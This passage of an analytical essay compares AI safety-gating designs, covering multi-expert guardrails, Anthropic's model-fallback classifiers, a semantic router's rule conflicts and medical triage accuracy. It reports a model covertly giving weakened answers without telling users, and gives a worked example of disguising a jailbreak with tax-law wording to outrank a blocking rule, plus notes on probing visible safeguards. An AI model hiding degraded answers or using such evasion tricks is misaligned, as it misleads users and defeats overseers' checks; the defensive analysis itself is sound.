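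If 1.9% of texts need the large model, the average check takes about 39 + 0.019 × 569 ≈ 50 milliseconds, compared with roughly 320 for the single-threshold version. At that speed, the extra delay seems a fairly weak reason to avoid a separate gate, although the cost of the server that runs it could still matter.

Broyde and Joshi emphasise that the two models shared no errors, but one would expect none if their mistakes were unrelated, since they would then share only about 1,000 × 0.011 × 0.008 ≈ 0.09 errors on average. The result does suggest that the models have no large blind spot in common on these texts, which is what a nuclear engineer would want from two safeguards.

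The bigger problem is that the benchmark is synthetic. A language model wrote the texts in matched pairs, one that followed the rules and one that broke exactly one of them, and clinical experts did not review the whole set. The small classifier trained on other texts from the same collection, so it may have learned patterns specific to the model that wrote them, while the large model had no such training. Real messages are messier. Most break no rules, but one message can break several. The accuracy figures are probably too high, and the simulation included no live traffic.

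The same researchers found that small classifiers can rely heavily on giveaway words. For another test, they wrote medical requests, both harmful and harmless, without words such as "fake", "bypass" and "without". They left the 335-million-parameter encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 79% of harmful requests in the ordinary set but only 53% in the set without the giveaway words. An engineer who reused a task router's general-purpose encoder to judge harm might run into this problem. On the ordinary set, training the encoder itself for the safety task raised accuracy from 88% to 93%.

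That is a modest argument for a classifier that specialises in safety. But the experiments included no task router, so they can't show whether the classifier would have done worse if it had also learned to choose models.

### Interference between kinds of harm

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They argue that even safety alone is too much for a single classifier, because different kinds of harm call for different standards. An AI agent that deletes someone's emails without permission has acted unsafely, yet the exchange may contain no abuse and nothing that looks like a cyberattack. A model that learns all these standards at once may blur them, a problem Mo and colleagues call task interference.

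To test this, Mo and colleagues assembled 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets and relabelled them under 15 categories of harm. Three language models agreed on the labels for 20,133 of these, and human annotators settled the rest. They then built RouteGuard, in which a router sends any conversation it detects as dangerous to one or more of five small expert models. The experts cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. If the router detects no danger, the system classifies the conversation as safe without sending it to an expert.

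They compared this with single safety models trained on the same data. The table shows how accurately each system distinguished safe from unsafe, along with a category score (micro F1, maximum 100) that rises when a system identifies the right kinds of harm and falls when it picks wrong ones. "New sources" are two datasets that none of the systems saw in training.

| System | Accuracy, familiar sources | Category score, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | Category score, new sources |
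|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 89.17% | 71.27 | 83.13% | 34.59 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 88.99% | 71.84 | 81.45% | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 88.20% | 70.35 | 84.77% | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard with a 4-billion router | 89.21% | 71.88 | 86.76% | 53.08 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard beat the 4-billion-parameter single model by only 0.04 percentage points at classifying content as safe or unsafe, and its category score was barely higher. RouteGuard also had more parameters, about 7 billion across its router and five experts. At the smallest size, the single model was more accurate, at 87.4% against 86.3%. If there was interference, it had very little effect on the single model's ability to tell safe from unsafe content.

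RouteGuard compares better on the new sources, with higher accuracy and much higher category scores than any single model in the table. But the single models also differ a lot from one another there. On a measure that combines how many unsafe conversations a system finds with how many of its warnings are correct, Llama Guard 3 and RouteGuard both scored 66.1, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.4. So some of the apparent benefit of specialists may come from comparing them with a single model that happened to do poorly on unfamiliar data.

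The clearest sign of interference is in the results for each expert. At identifying the type of agent safety violation, an expert with 0.6 billion parameters scored 94.4, while a single model of the same size scored 80.6 and one with 8 billion parameters scored 83.1. On social risks, though, single models with 4 or 8 billion parameters beat the experts of the same size. This makes sense if interference depends on how unusual a task is. Agent violations look unlike the rest, so a specialist helps. Hate speech has more in common with other harmful text, so a larger general model may benefit from training on all of it.

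Mo and colleagues also added the five areas of harm one at a time. Single models retrained on each new area in turn got worse at identifying categories overall. RouteGuard did better because its old experts stayed unchanged and only the router needed retraining. This matters for a service whose safety rules change often, since an update to one area need not affect the experts for the others. However, the router was retrained on a sample from all the areas so far, while the single models were trained on the new areas in sequence. Mixing some old examples into their training might have narrowed the gap.

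RouteGuard is awkward evidence for a separate gate because a single output from its router determines both whether a conversation needs inspection and which models should inspect it. A harmful conversation that the router classifies as safe never reaches an expert. In this respect, the router, the best-known part of the system, works more like a one-step design than a gate-first one, and it got the best results in the comparison on new sources.

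### Would harm and difficulty interfere?

Mo and colleagues' router picks an expert based on the type of threat, not cost or speed, and none of their models had to learn how difficult a request was. They are clear that they were not studying ordinary task routing.

One could argue that interference should be worse between harm and difficulty than between two kinds of harm, because harm and difficulty have even less in common. The agent-safety results suggest this. A classifier has limited capacity, and the capacity it uses to recognise hard mathematics is not available for recognising disguised requests for poison.

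But two tasks can differ without conflicting. Standards for two kinds of harm can clash, since the same email deletion may count as a violation under one and as nothing under the other, and a model that outputs a single list of categories has to resolve the conflict. Rating a chemistry question as difficult doesn't conflict in this way with rating it as dangerous or safe. A classifier with a separate output for each rating could learn both from the same text, and learning about difficulty might even help it classify technical requests. Šléher and colleagues found that stricter rejection made routing worse, but this came from a shared threshold, so it doesn't show that learning both tasks was the problem.

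An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train four versions of one encoder: one on harm alone, one on difficulty alone, one on both with separate outputs, and one on both with a single combined label. They would test all four on disguised harmful requests and on topics absent from the training data. If the version with separate outputs caught as much harm as the version trained on harm alone, interference would be a poor reason to keep the classifiers apart. None of these three studies ran this comparison. The tiny gap between RouteGuard and a single model on familiar data suggests that any loss on the basic harm verdict might be small, but the gap on new sources is a reason not to assume this for requests unlike the training data.

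## The case for two verdicts in one system

The two-verdict design judges harm separately from the choice of model, but the two verdicts can share computation or the action that follows. The main argument for it is that a request can be too risky for one model and safe for another, so a service that knows which model will answer can judge harm more precisely than one that doesn't. Anthropic's fallback system works this way. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router is a more detailed example of how to combine separate verdicts and what can go wrong.

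### Too risky for which model?

Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is weaker than Fable 5 at long research tasks, so biology questions don't trigger a fallback to another model. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so it has classifiers like Fable's that send dual-use questions (which could help a legitimate researcher or an attacker) to Opus 5. The same virology question could trigger a fallback on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5.

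A gate that gave a single yes-or-no verdict before anyone had chosen a model couldn't make this distinction. Applying Fable's standard to everyone would block questions that Opus 5 can safely answer, while applying Opus 5's standard would leave Fable open to misuse. The gate could instead pass on a risk estimate, and the system could set a separate limit for each model, but that would amount to a two-verdict design.

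Who is asking also matters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A classifier that reads only the request can't determine whether the sender has been through that process.

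### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged.

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted this approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design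 a dangerous virus.

Helpful and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It accepted that biologists would be frustrated for a while because it wanted everyone else to be able to use the model and because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

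Fallback made this choice easier to defend because a user whose harmless question set off the classifier still got an answer from a strong model, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Less harmful false alarms also justify a lower threshold for flagging requests.

### Stricter on hacking, looser on biology

Over the summer, Anthropic changed two of its classifiers in opposite directions. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide a way to exploit one. Fable 5 returned from suspension on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, according to Anthropic, the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during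 routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, which led to the 85% cut in biology fallbacks. The launch version deliberately flagged many requests that were very likely harmless, to leave a wide safety margin. Anthropic asked internal and outside experts to comment on the new rules before it retrained the classifier. Fable can now usually explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help with more clinical work. A large share of dual-use requests still trigger a fallback, including ones about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

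With separate outputs, Anthropic could become stricter about hacking without also becoming stricter about biology. This directly supports only separating two kinds of harm, but the same reasoning applies to model choice, since a new rule about hacking shouldn't change which model answers a tax question.

The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, not just false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rate of missed harm before or after the change. Most of the drop probably comes from fewer false alarms, because the launch version flagged almost all biology questions and most of those are harmless.

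### What applies to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's current rules cover Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The table compares them with the rules at launch.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers almost all questions | Opus 5 answers many dual-use questions |
| Building frontier language models | Fable gives a weakened answer without telling the user | Opus 5 answers a narrow set of requests, and the user sees a notice |
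| Copying the model or extracting its reasoning | Opus 4.8 answers | Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, with no fallback |

The kind of harm now determines whether another model takes over and, if so, which one. An output that meant only "use a weaker model" couldn't make these distinctions.

A false alarm can affect much more than one answer, because after a fallback the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, though editing it often helps.

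Users who have turned off automatic switching can edit a flagged message or manually send it to a less capable model. For developers who use Claude through its API, switching is off unless they set it up. The setting changes only what happens after a request is flagged, so the same classifiers still check every request.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5's launch restriction on building the most advanced language models worked differently from the others. When the system detected such a request, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety and abilities, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

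AI researchers noticed the hidden limits within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected some of their objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the limits strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

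The protest was mainly about secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert described the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views. Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the restriction. Its explanation, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a switch learns that the last wording failed and can try another. A hidden safeguard doesn't have to withstand this, so it can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. When Anthropic announced the change, it warned that users might see more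 false positives while it refined its classifiers.

If a hidden limit catches a harmless request, the user doesn't know to rephrase it, try another tool or report the mistake. A researcher might conclude from a weakened answer that a good idea doesn't work. Users can recover much more easily from a visible false alarm, so having a few more of them seems acceptable.

Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. He objected to the rule rather than the two-verdict design, which can enforce bad rules as easily as good ones.

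### The cost to legitimate users

A common objection to fallback is that it gives worse service to people who have done nothing wrong. At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions included a fallback, but the rate could vary widely between users. A biologist might see fallbacks every day, while an accountant might never see one. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

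A false alarm can cost money too. If a biology, distillation or frontier-development classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, and it charges separately for any answer from Opus. Anthropic says that charging for these blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these classifiers have the lowest false-alarm rates of all its classifiers. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point.

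The best reply is that a refusal would usually be worse than fallback. A gate-first service with the same classifier and threshold would flag the same harmless requests and give those users no answer. Verification programmes also help some of the users fallback affects most, but the life sciences programme is for organisations, so students and independent researchers may not benefit.

A system can also check a flagged request again instead of refusing it or falling back to another model. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an additional safety check while the user waits, and the original model continues if the check finds the answer safe. The user may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, but OpenAI does not make this switch silently. When the second check corrects a false alarm, the user waits longer but still gets the original model's answer. An account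 with many recent risky requests may temporarily have everything it sends to the affected models checked this way, which could be tiresome for a legitimate security researcher.

Fallback also has a safety risk that refusal doesn't, because an attacker still gets a response from a fairly strong model. That risk is acceptable only if the model lacks the dangerous ability or has good enough safeguards of its own. The operator has to recheck this whenever it changes the fallback model.

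### How the vLLM Semantic Router combines signals

Fable's classifiers are separate from Fable itself, so its harm verdict and model choice mainly share an action. In Opus 5, the two also share computation. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's internal numbers on every request and passes on anything it flags.

The vLLM Semantic Router measures up to thirteen properties of a request, called signals. They include the topic, language, length and difficulty, and signs of a jailbreak. Each signal gives a yes-or-no result and a confidence between 0 and 1.

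Difficulty and jailbreaks can use the same arithmetic. The software converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored examples:

difficulty score = similarity to the nearest hard example − similarity to the nearest easy example

jailbreak score = similarity to the nearest jailbreak example − similarity to the nearest harmless example

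Suppose a request to prove a theorem has similarities of 0.62 to a hard example, 0.41 to an easy one, 0.30 to a jailbreak and 0.55 to a harmless message. Subtracting the second number in each pair from the first gives a difficulty score of 0.21 and a jailbreak score of −0.25. With both thresholds at 0.10, the software classifies the request as hard and not a jailbreak. It might classify a request to ignore all instructions and tell a joke as easy and a jailbreak. One embedding model can therefore support two verdicts, each with its own examples and threshold.

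This method finds only messages that resemble known attacks. A plainly worded request for a poison recipe might not look like a jailbreak, so an operator would need another signal to catch it.

Engineers combine the signals in rules that use AND, OR and NOT. A rule might send a request to a strong model if the request is difficult AND NOT a jailbreak. Each rule also has a priority and a list of models that may answer. When a rule applies, the software chooses a model from the rule's list, typically by weighing quality against cost.

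The list lets a safety rule limit which models can be used without becoming part of the cost calculation. Suppose a hospital scores each model as quality minus half its cost. A cloud model with quality 0.95 and cost 0.20 scores 0.85, while a model on the hospital's own computers, with quality 0.70 and cost 0.30, scores 0.55. If the hospital subtracted 0.20 from the cloud model's score for the privacy risk, the cloud model would still win, 0.65 to 0.55. A rule that allows only the hospital's own model for patient data prevents this, because no gain in quality or price can outweigh the rule.

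### One base model, several small adapters

Running a separate classifier for each signal would use a lot of memory. The router instead keeps one base model of about 150 million parameters and adds a small adapter for each task. The adapter changes a table of the model's numbers, W, as follows:

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With B at 768 by 32 and A at 32 by 768, the two contain only 49,152 between them. *vLLM Semantic Router* reports that six classifiers need 575 megabytes this way, compared with 3,438 for six full models. The estimate seems to count only one pair of small tables per adapter, and real adapters may change many layers, but the saving would still be large.

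Adapters save memory rather than computation, because each task still needs its own pass through the model. The paper describes safety checks as adding no delay, since they run alongside the other classifiers. Its own timings suggest otherwise when they all share one graphics processor:

| Length of request | One classifier | Three classifiers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 6.0 ms | 19 ms |
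| 4,096 tokens | 57.6 ms | 167 ms |

Running three classifiers at once took about as long as running them one after another would have. A safety check adds only a little delay if it has spare hardware, but the delay grows when many requests arrive together.

The evidence on accuracy is more limited. The tests show that the rules work as configured, but a large-scale evaluation of routing quality was still being prepared when the paper appeared in June 2026.

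### Six ways for rules to conflict

More than one rule can match the same request. Production systems then follow the highest-priority rule by default, regardless of the other signals' confidence. Liu and colleagues list six kinds of conflict that can result.

| Conflict | What goes wrong | Can software find it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | A rule requires something impossible, such as "mathematics and not mathematics", so it never applies | Yes, if the signals are exact |
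| Structural shadowing | A higher-priority rule covers every case that a lower one covers, so the lower one never acts | Yes, if the signals are exact |
| Structural redundancy | Two rules have equivalent conditions, so the lower-priority one never acts | Yes, if the signals are exact |
| Probable conflict | Two signals often fire on the same real requests | Partly: for embeddings, it can check whether the signals overlap |
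| Soft shadowing | A higher-priority rule usually wins even when the other signal is far more confident | Not from the rules alone |
| Calibration conflict | Two categories are separate on paper, but the classifier fires for both near the boundary | Not without knowing what users will ask |

Exact signals, such as a keyword match or a user's group, are either present or absent. The other signals are estimates, and they cause the harder conflicts. The physics question described earlier, which went to a mathematics model, is an example of a calibration conflict.

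Embedding signals can easily overlap by accident. Each signal covers the requests within a certain angle of a central example. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, that angle is about 37 degrees, so two signals overlap if their centres are less than about 74 degrees apart. That only requires a similarity above 0.28 between the centres, so even fairly different topics can overlap. This calculation doesn't measure how many real requests fall in the overlap.

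A conflict matters more when one of the rules is about safety. Consider an invented bank with two rules:

- **Block:** if the jailbreak score is at least 0.9, refuse. Priority 1001.
- **Finance:** if the economics score is at least 0.5, use the strongest model. Priority 1100.

An attacker writes a jailbreak that mentions tax law. It scores 0.97 for jailbreak and 0.52 for economics, so it matches both the jailbreak rule and the finance rule. The finance rule has the higher priority, so the bank's strongest model receives the attack despite the high jailbreak score.

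The router can also choose the rule with the highest confidence, which would block this request. But the attacker could add more about tax until the economics score was higher, and the finance rule would win again, as chemistry beat harm in the earlier example.

### Do priorities undo the separation?

The bank's mistake supports a serious objection to the two-verdict design. Harm and model choice have separate scores, but if their rules compete, an engineer who edits a routing rule can accidentally switch off a safety rule. The software also calculates only the signals that some active rule uses, so deleting the last rule about jailbreaks would stop the jailbreak detector.

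The router can warn engineers about two rules that use the same type of signal without excluding each other, but it would miss the bank's mistake because the bank's rules use different types, topic and jailbreak. Engineers can also write test requests with the expected result for each, but these would reveal the problem only if someone thought to include a jailbreak about tax law.

A more dependable solution is the fixed order mentioned earlier, with safety checks first. Liu and colleagues have added tiers to the router, which let engineers set this order and then compare topics by confidence. They also propose writing the rules as a decision tree, which would force engineers to specify the outcome of every case, but they leave this to future work. With safety in the top tier, the router behaves much like a gate-first system, except that both decisions still depend on the same software.

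Operators sometimes link safety rules to topic deliberately. For example, an operator might block financial questions with jailbreak scores above 0.4, but block other requests only above 0.65. If the topic classifier fails to recognise a financial question, a jailbreak with a score of 0.5 gets through. This is tolerable if 0.65 is an acceptable threshold for ordinary requests, because the mistake only removes some extra protection. Relaxing a safety rule for a trusted topic is riskier, because attackers can disguise their requests to match that topic.

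Even when the rules conflict, separate verdicts leave a clearer record than a single label would. An engineer could see in the bank's log that the finance rule overrode the jailbreak signal, and fix the problem by changing one priority.

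## How accurate triage is when danger and resources share a scale

Because the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) combines danger and resources in one scale, it is hard to tell whether a nurse who gives a patient the wrong level misjudged the danger or the resources the patient needed.

The largest study is the Californian one mentioned earlier, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. By the study's definitions, nurses chose the right level in 67.8% of visits, too urgent a level in 28.9%, and one that wasn't urgent enough in 3.3%. Overtriage was therefore almost nine times as common as undertriage. These figures may not hold for the index's current fifth edition.

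### Working backwards from the treatment

Nobody can look up how urgent a case truly was, so five emergency physicians and three nurses on the team inferred it from the care each patient received. They listed interventions and ranked them by how critical they were. The top group covers life-saving care within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube or admission to intensive care, as well as deaths in the department. The second group includes similar care given later, breathing support through a mask, and certain powerful drugs. "Critical treatment" below means anything in these two groups.

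The team then decided what would make each ESI level wrong.

| Level given | Too low if the patient | Too high if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (cannot be too low) | used fewer than two resources and had no critical treatment |
| 2 | had life-saving care in the first hour | used fewer than two resources |
| 3 | had any critical treatment | used fewer than two resources |
| 4 | had any listed intervention, entered hospital, or used two or more resources | used no resources |
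| 5 | had any listed intervention, entered hospital, or used any resource | (cannot be too high) |

To check these rules, clinicians read 200 patient records without knowing the computer's result, and they agreed with it 96% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about pain, long consultations and social problems, which are hard to extract from electronic records. The rules also use hindsight, so a patient who was stable at triage and collapsed two hours later counts as the nurse's error.

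### Few critical patients, and a third of them missed

An undertriage rate of 3.3% sounds reassuring only because so few patients are in great danger. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3, 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical treatment | 109,000 | 57,000 | 166,000 |
| No critical treatment | 854,000 | 4,295,000 | 5,149,000 |

Only 3.1% of visits, about 166,000, involved a critical treatment. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 in 65.9% of these and missed the other 57,000, or about 1% of all visits. Even if they had missed all 166,000, the misses would have been only 3.1% of visits. For an AI service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that lets everything through would have an even lower error rate of 0.1%.

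The missed patients varied in how ill they were. Of the roughly 28,400 patients who had life-saving care in the first hour, 39% had been placed at level 1, 47% at level 2, and the other 14%, or 4,014 people, at level 3, 4 or 5. So about 53,000 of the 57,000 misses involved less immediate critical treatment. One common example was concentrated glucose for low blood sugar, which nearly 12,000 patients at level 3 received. More than half of them were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar, so the nurse might have anticipated the problem. But the misses also included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients in septic shock at level 3 who needed a ventilator.

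This range of severity helps explain why other studies give better figures. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with about 511,000 patients. Most of these studies counted a patient as high-urgency at level 1 or 2. The pooled sensitivity was 82% both for patients who died soon afterwards and for those who went to intensive care. It is fairer to compare that 82% with the result for Californian patients who needed life-saving care in the first hour than with the 65.9% figure. Nurses gave 86% of those Californian patients level 1 or 2.

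The pooled figure is also rather uncertain. For intensive care, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 91%, and single studies ranged from 55% to 100%. Wandl and colleagues think the ESI works reasonably well for sorting patients quickly with little information, but they call relying on triage alone unacceptable because it misses about one in five critically ill patients.

### What the overtriage count measures

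A false alarm in triage ought to mean that the nurse thought a patient was in danger who wasn't. Most of the 1.54 million overtriaged visits in the Californian study probably don't fit that description. The published figures allow a rough breakdown:

| Level given | Resources used | Visits | Share of overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 554,000 | 36% |
| 2 or 3 | None | 374,000 | 24% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | Almost always one | 609,000 | 40% |

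Every patient in the first row should have been at level 5, which differs from level 4 only in the expected resources, so more than a third of the overtriage came from wrong guesses about tests and treatments. The same is true of every patient placed at level 3 in the other two rows. A nurse who chose level 3 had already decided that the patient wasn't high-risk, so the mistake was expecting two kinds of resource when the patient used one or none. The main exception is level 2, but nurses used level 3 three and a half times as often as level 2.

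The count also leaves out many real false alarms. Under the study's rules, a patient who had a blood test and an X-ray but no critical treatment is correctly triaged at level 3, 2 or 1, because a patient who used two resources can't be rated "too high". If a nurse mistook a pulled muscle for a heart attack and the doctor ordered two kinds of test, the study would not count the mistake as an error.

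The earlier table shows 854,000 patients who were rated level 1 or 2 but received no critical treatment. Many of those ratings were surely right, since level 2 also covers severe pain and people who might easily deteriorate. But the overtriage rate doesn't show how many were right, and it could be higher or lower than the true rate of false alarms about danger.

Undertriage has a milder version of the problem. Of the 176,000 undertriaged visits, about 105,000 were at levels 4 and 5 and involved extra resources, a hospital admission or a less critical intervention. Some of these patients may have been quite ill, but many needed only one more test than the nurse expected.

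A department could lower its 32.2% error rate by teaching nurses to better predict which patients will need X-rays, without catching any more strokes. A single accuracy score for a one-step AI classifier could mislead developers in the same way. The score would rise as the classifier got better at spotting questions a cheap model can answer, even if it missed as many dangerous requests as before.

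### Children's visits

The figures for children look much worse. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers 1,016,816 visits to the same 21 departments over the same five years. Nurses chose the right level in only 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. Sax also worked on this study, and The Hospitalist reported that she and her colleagues wrote that the ESI had "poor sensitivity" for critically ill children.

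Part of the overtriage may reflect how doctors treat children. A feverish toddler often needs an examination, some paracetamol and answers to a parent's questions, none of which counts as a resource. A nurse who assigns level 3 in case the child needs tests will usually have overtriaged by the resource count, but it's hard to call the caution a mistake.

The problem is clearer in mental health visits. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) covers visits by 5- to 17-year-olds for behavioural and mental health problems at 15 American emergency departments between 2021 and 2023. Nurses put 83.5% of the children at level 2. Among the 74,564 visits with complete records, the researchers classed 34.4% as correctly triaged, 57.1% as overtriaged and 8.5% as undertriaged.

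These rates are close to the Californian ones, but they are based on a different definition of correct triage. For level 2 to count as correct here, the child generally needed abnormal vital signs, reduced consciousness, a pain score of at least 7 or an emergency drug. Resources didn't count at that level, so this definition is closer to a test of danger, though mainly physical danger. The ESI handbook also recommends level 2 for a child who is a danger to themselves or others, but the database didn't record that. A suicidal teenager with normal vital signs and no pain would count as overtriaged even though the nurse had followed the handbook.

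There were probably many such children. Suicide or self-injury was the main diagnosis in 23% of visits and depression in another 25%. The published totals also imply that the hospital admitted, transferred or kept for observation at least 2,100 of the "overtriaged" children at levels 1 and 2, and the true number could be several times higher. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information may have inflated the overtriage rate.

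The ESI's definition of a resource also fits these patients badly. Having a staff member watch a child continuously can use more of a department's capacity than a blood test, but it doesn't count as a resource. Australia has a separate mental health scale that describes symptoms and behaviour at each of five levels. When one American children's department adopted an Australian scale, injuries to staff fell and visits got shorter. The department also changed its staffing and rooms at the same time, so the scale may not have caused these improvements.

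### The crowded middle

In the Californian study, 61.4% of adults were placed at level 3. ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, gives a typical range of 50 to 70%. The most urgent patients see a doctor within minutes, and the least urgent often go to a separate fast-track area. Level 3 patients have a less predictable course and wait a long time.

The resource rule helps fill this level, since many patients who aren't high-risk need at least a blood test and a scan. A young man with a probable kidney stone and a frail woman with vague abdominal pain can both qualify, and the label doesn't help staff decide which of them to see first.

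Missed critical patients are very hard to find in such a large group. Even if all 57,000 of the missed Californian patients had been at level 3, they would have made up only about one in 57 patients at that level. Hoffmann and colleagues worry that when nearly everyone has the same level, staff have to rely on their own impressions to decide who goes first, which leaves more room for bias.

### Unequal errors between groups

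Sax and colleagues compared groups of adults after adjusting for age, illness, vital signs, department and other factors. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women. Hispanic and White adults had about the same adjusted risks. Undertriage was also 30% more likely among people who took insulin or a similar drug, and 37% more likely among those who had recently been in intensive care.

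Among children with mental health problems, the raw undertriage rates hardly differed, at 8.1% for Hispanic children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for White children. After adjustment for the hospital and other details of the visit, Hispanic children had 46% higher odds of undertriage than White children, and Black children had 28% higher odds. Children whose families preferred Spanish had 31% higher odds than those whose families preferred English. Comparing children within the same hospital seems right, but when adjustment changes the results this much, their accuracy depends on whether the researchers adjusted for the right factors.

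Biased triage is one possible explanation, and a nurse who doesn't call an interpreter could easily miss something important. But the way these studies define an error can also create or hide a difference. Suppose two equally ill patients arrive and both receive level 3. The doctor orders a blood test and an X-ray for one, but only an X-ray for the other because she takes his complaint less seriously. The second patient now counts as overtriaged. If both had received level 4, the first would count as undertriaged and the second as correctly triaged, so the patient who got worse care would seem to have been triaged more accurately.

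Hoffmann and colleagues themselves make this point about biased use of resources. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) adds that unequal access to healthcare also confounds these comparisons. If some groups have nowhere else to go with minor problems, it might be accurate to rate them as less urgent on average for the same complaint. A record of danger that didn't depend on later tests would remove only one source of doubt.

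### Scales that rank urgency alone

If sharing a scale makes triage less accurate, departments that leave resources out should do better. The Manchester Triage System, for example, does not count the tests a patient will need. The nurse picks one of 53 flowcharts to match the patient's complaint and works down from the most serious signs, lowering the urgency with each sign ruled out. The Canadian scale also ranks patients by signs and symptoms.

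*Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems. Only the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the Manchester system and the Canadian scale had enough comparable evaluations to analyse. For adults who went on to intensive care, sensitivity ranged from 58% to 88% across two evaluations of the ESI and three of the Manchester system. For children, it ranged from 71% to 93% across three evaluations of the Canadian scale and one of the Manchester system. Results varied so much between hospitals that the reviewers could not calculate an average, and they found no reason to prefer any of the three systems.

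One study in the review compared the ESI and the Manchester system directly. The Manchester system undertriaged 8.3% of patients and the ESI 13.5%, but the Manchester system also overtriaged more, so lower thresholds for urgency could explain the whole difference. Two-thirds of the 66 studies in the review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. In many of the direct comparisons, the same nurse applied both scales, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

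The ESI did better in a newer and much larger comparison. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) covers 696,518 visits to Dutch emergency departments. Some departments used the ESI, some the Manchester system and some the Netherlands Triage Standard, which, like the Manchester system, ranks urgency alone. The researchers merged the two lowest levels of each scale into a "not urgent" group.

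| | ESI | Manchester | Netherlands Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients classed as not urgent | 12.9% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Hospital admissions from that group | 3.9% | 23.1% | 34.3% |
| Deaths in hospital from that group | 0.8% | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| Blood tests within that group | 12% | 34% | 47% |
| Patients one step up (level 3 on the ESI) | 68.7% | 50.1% | 35.4% |

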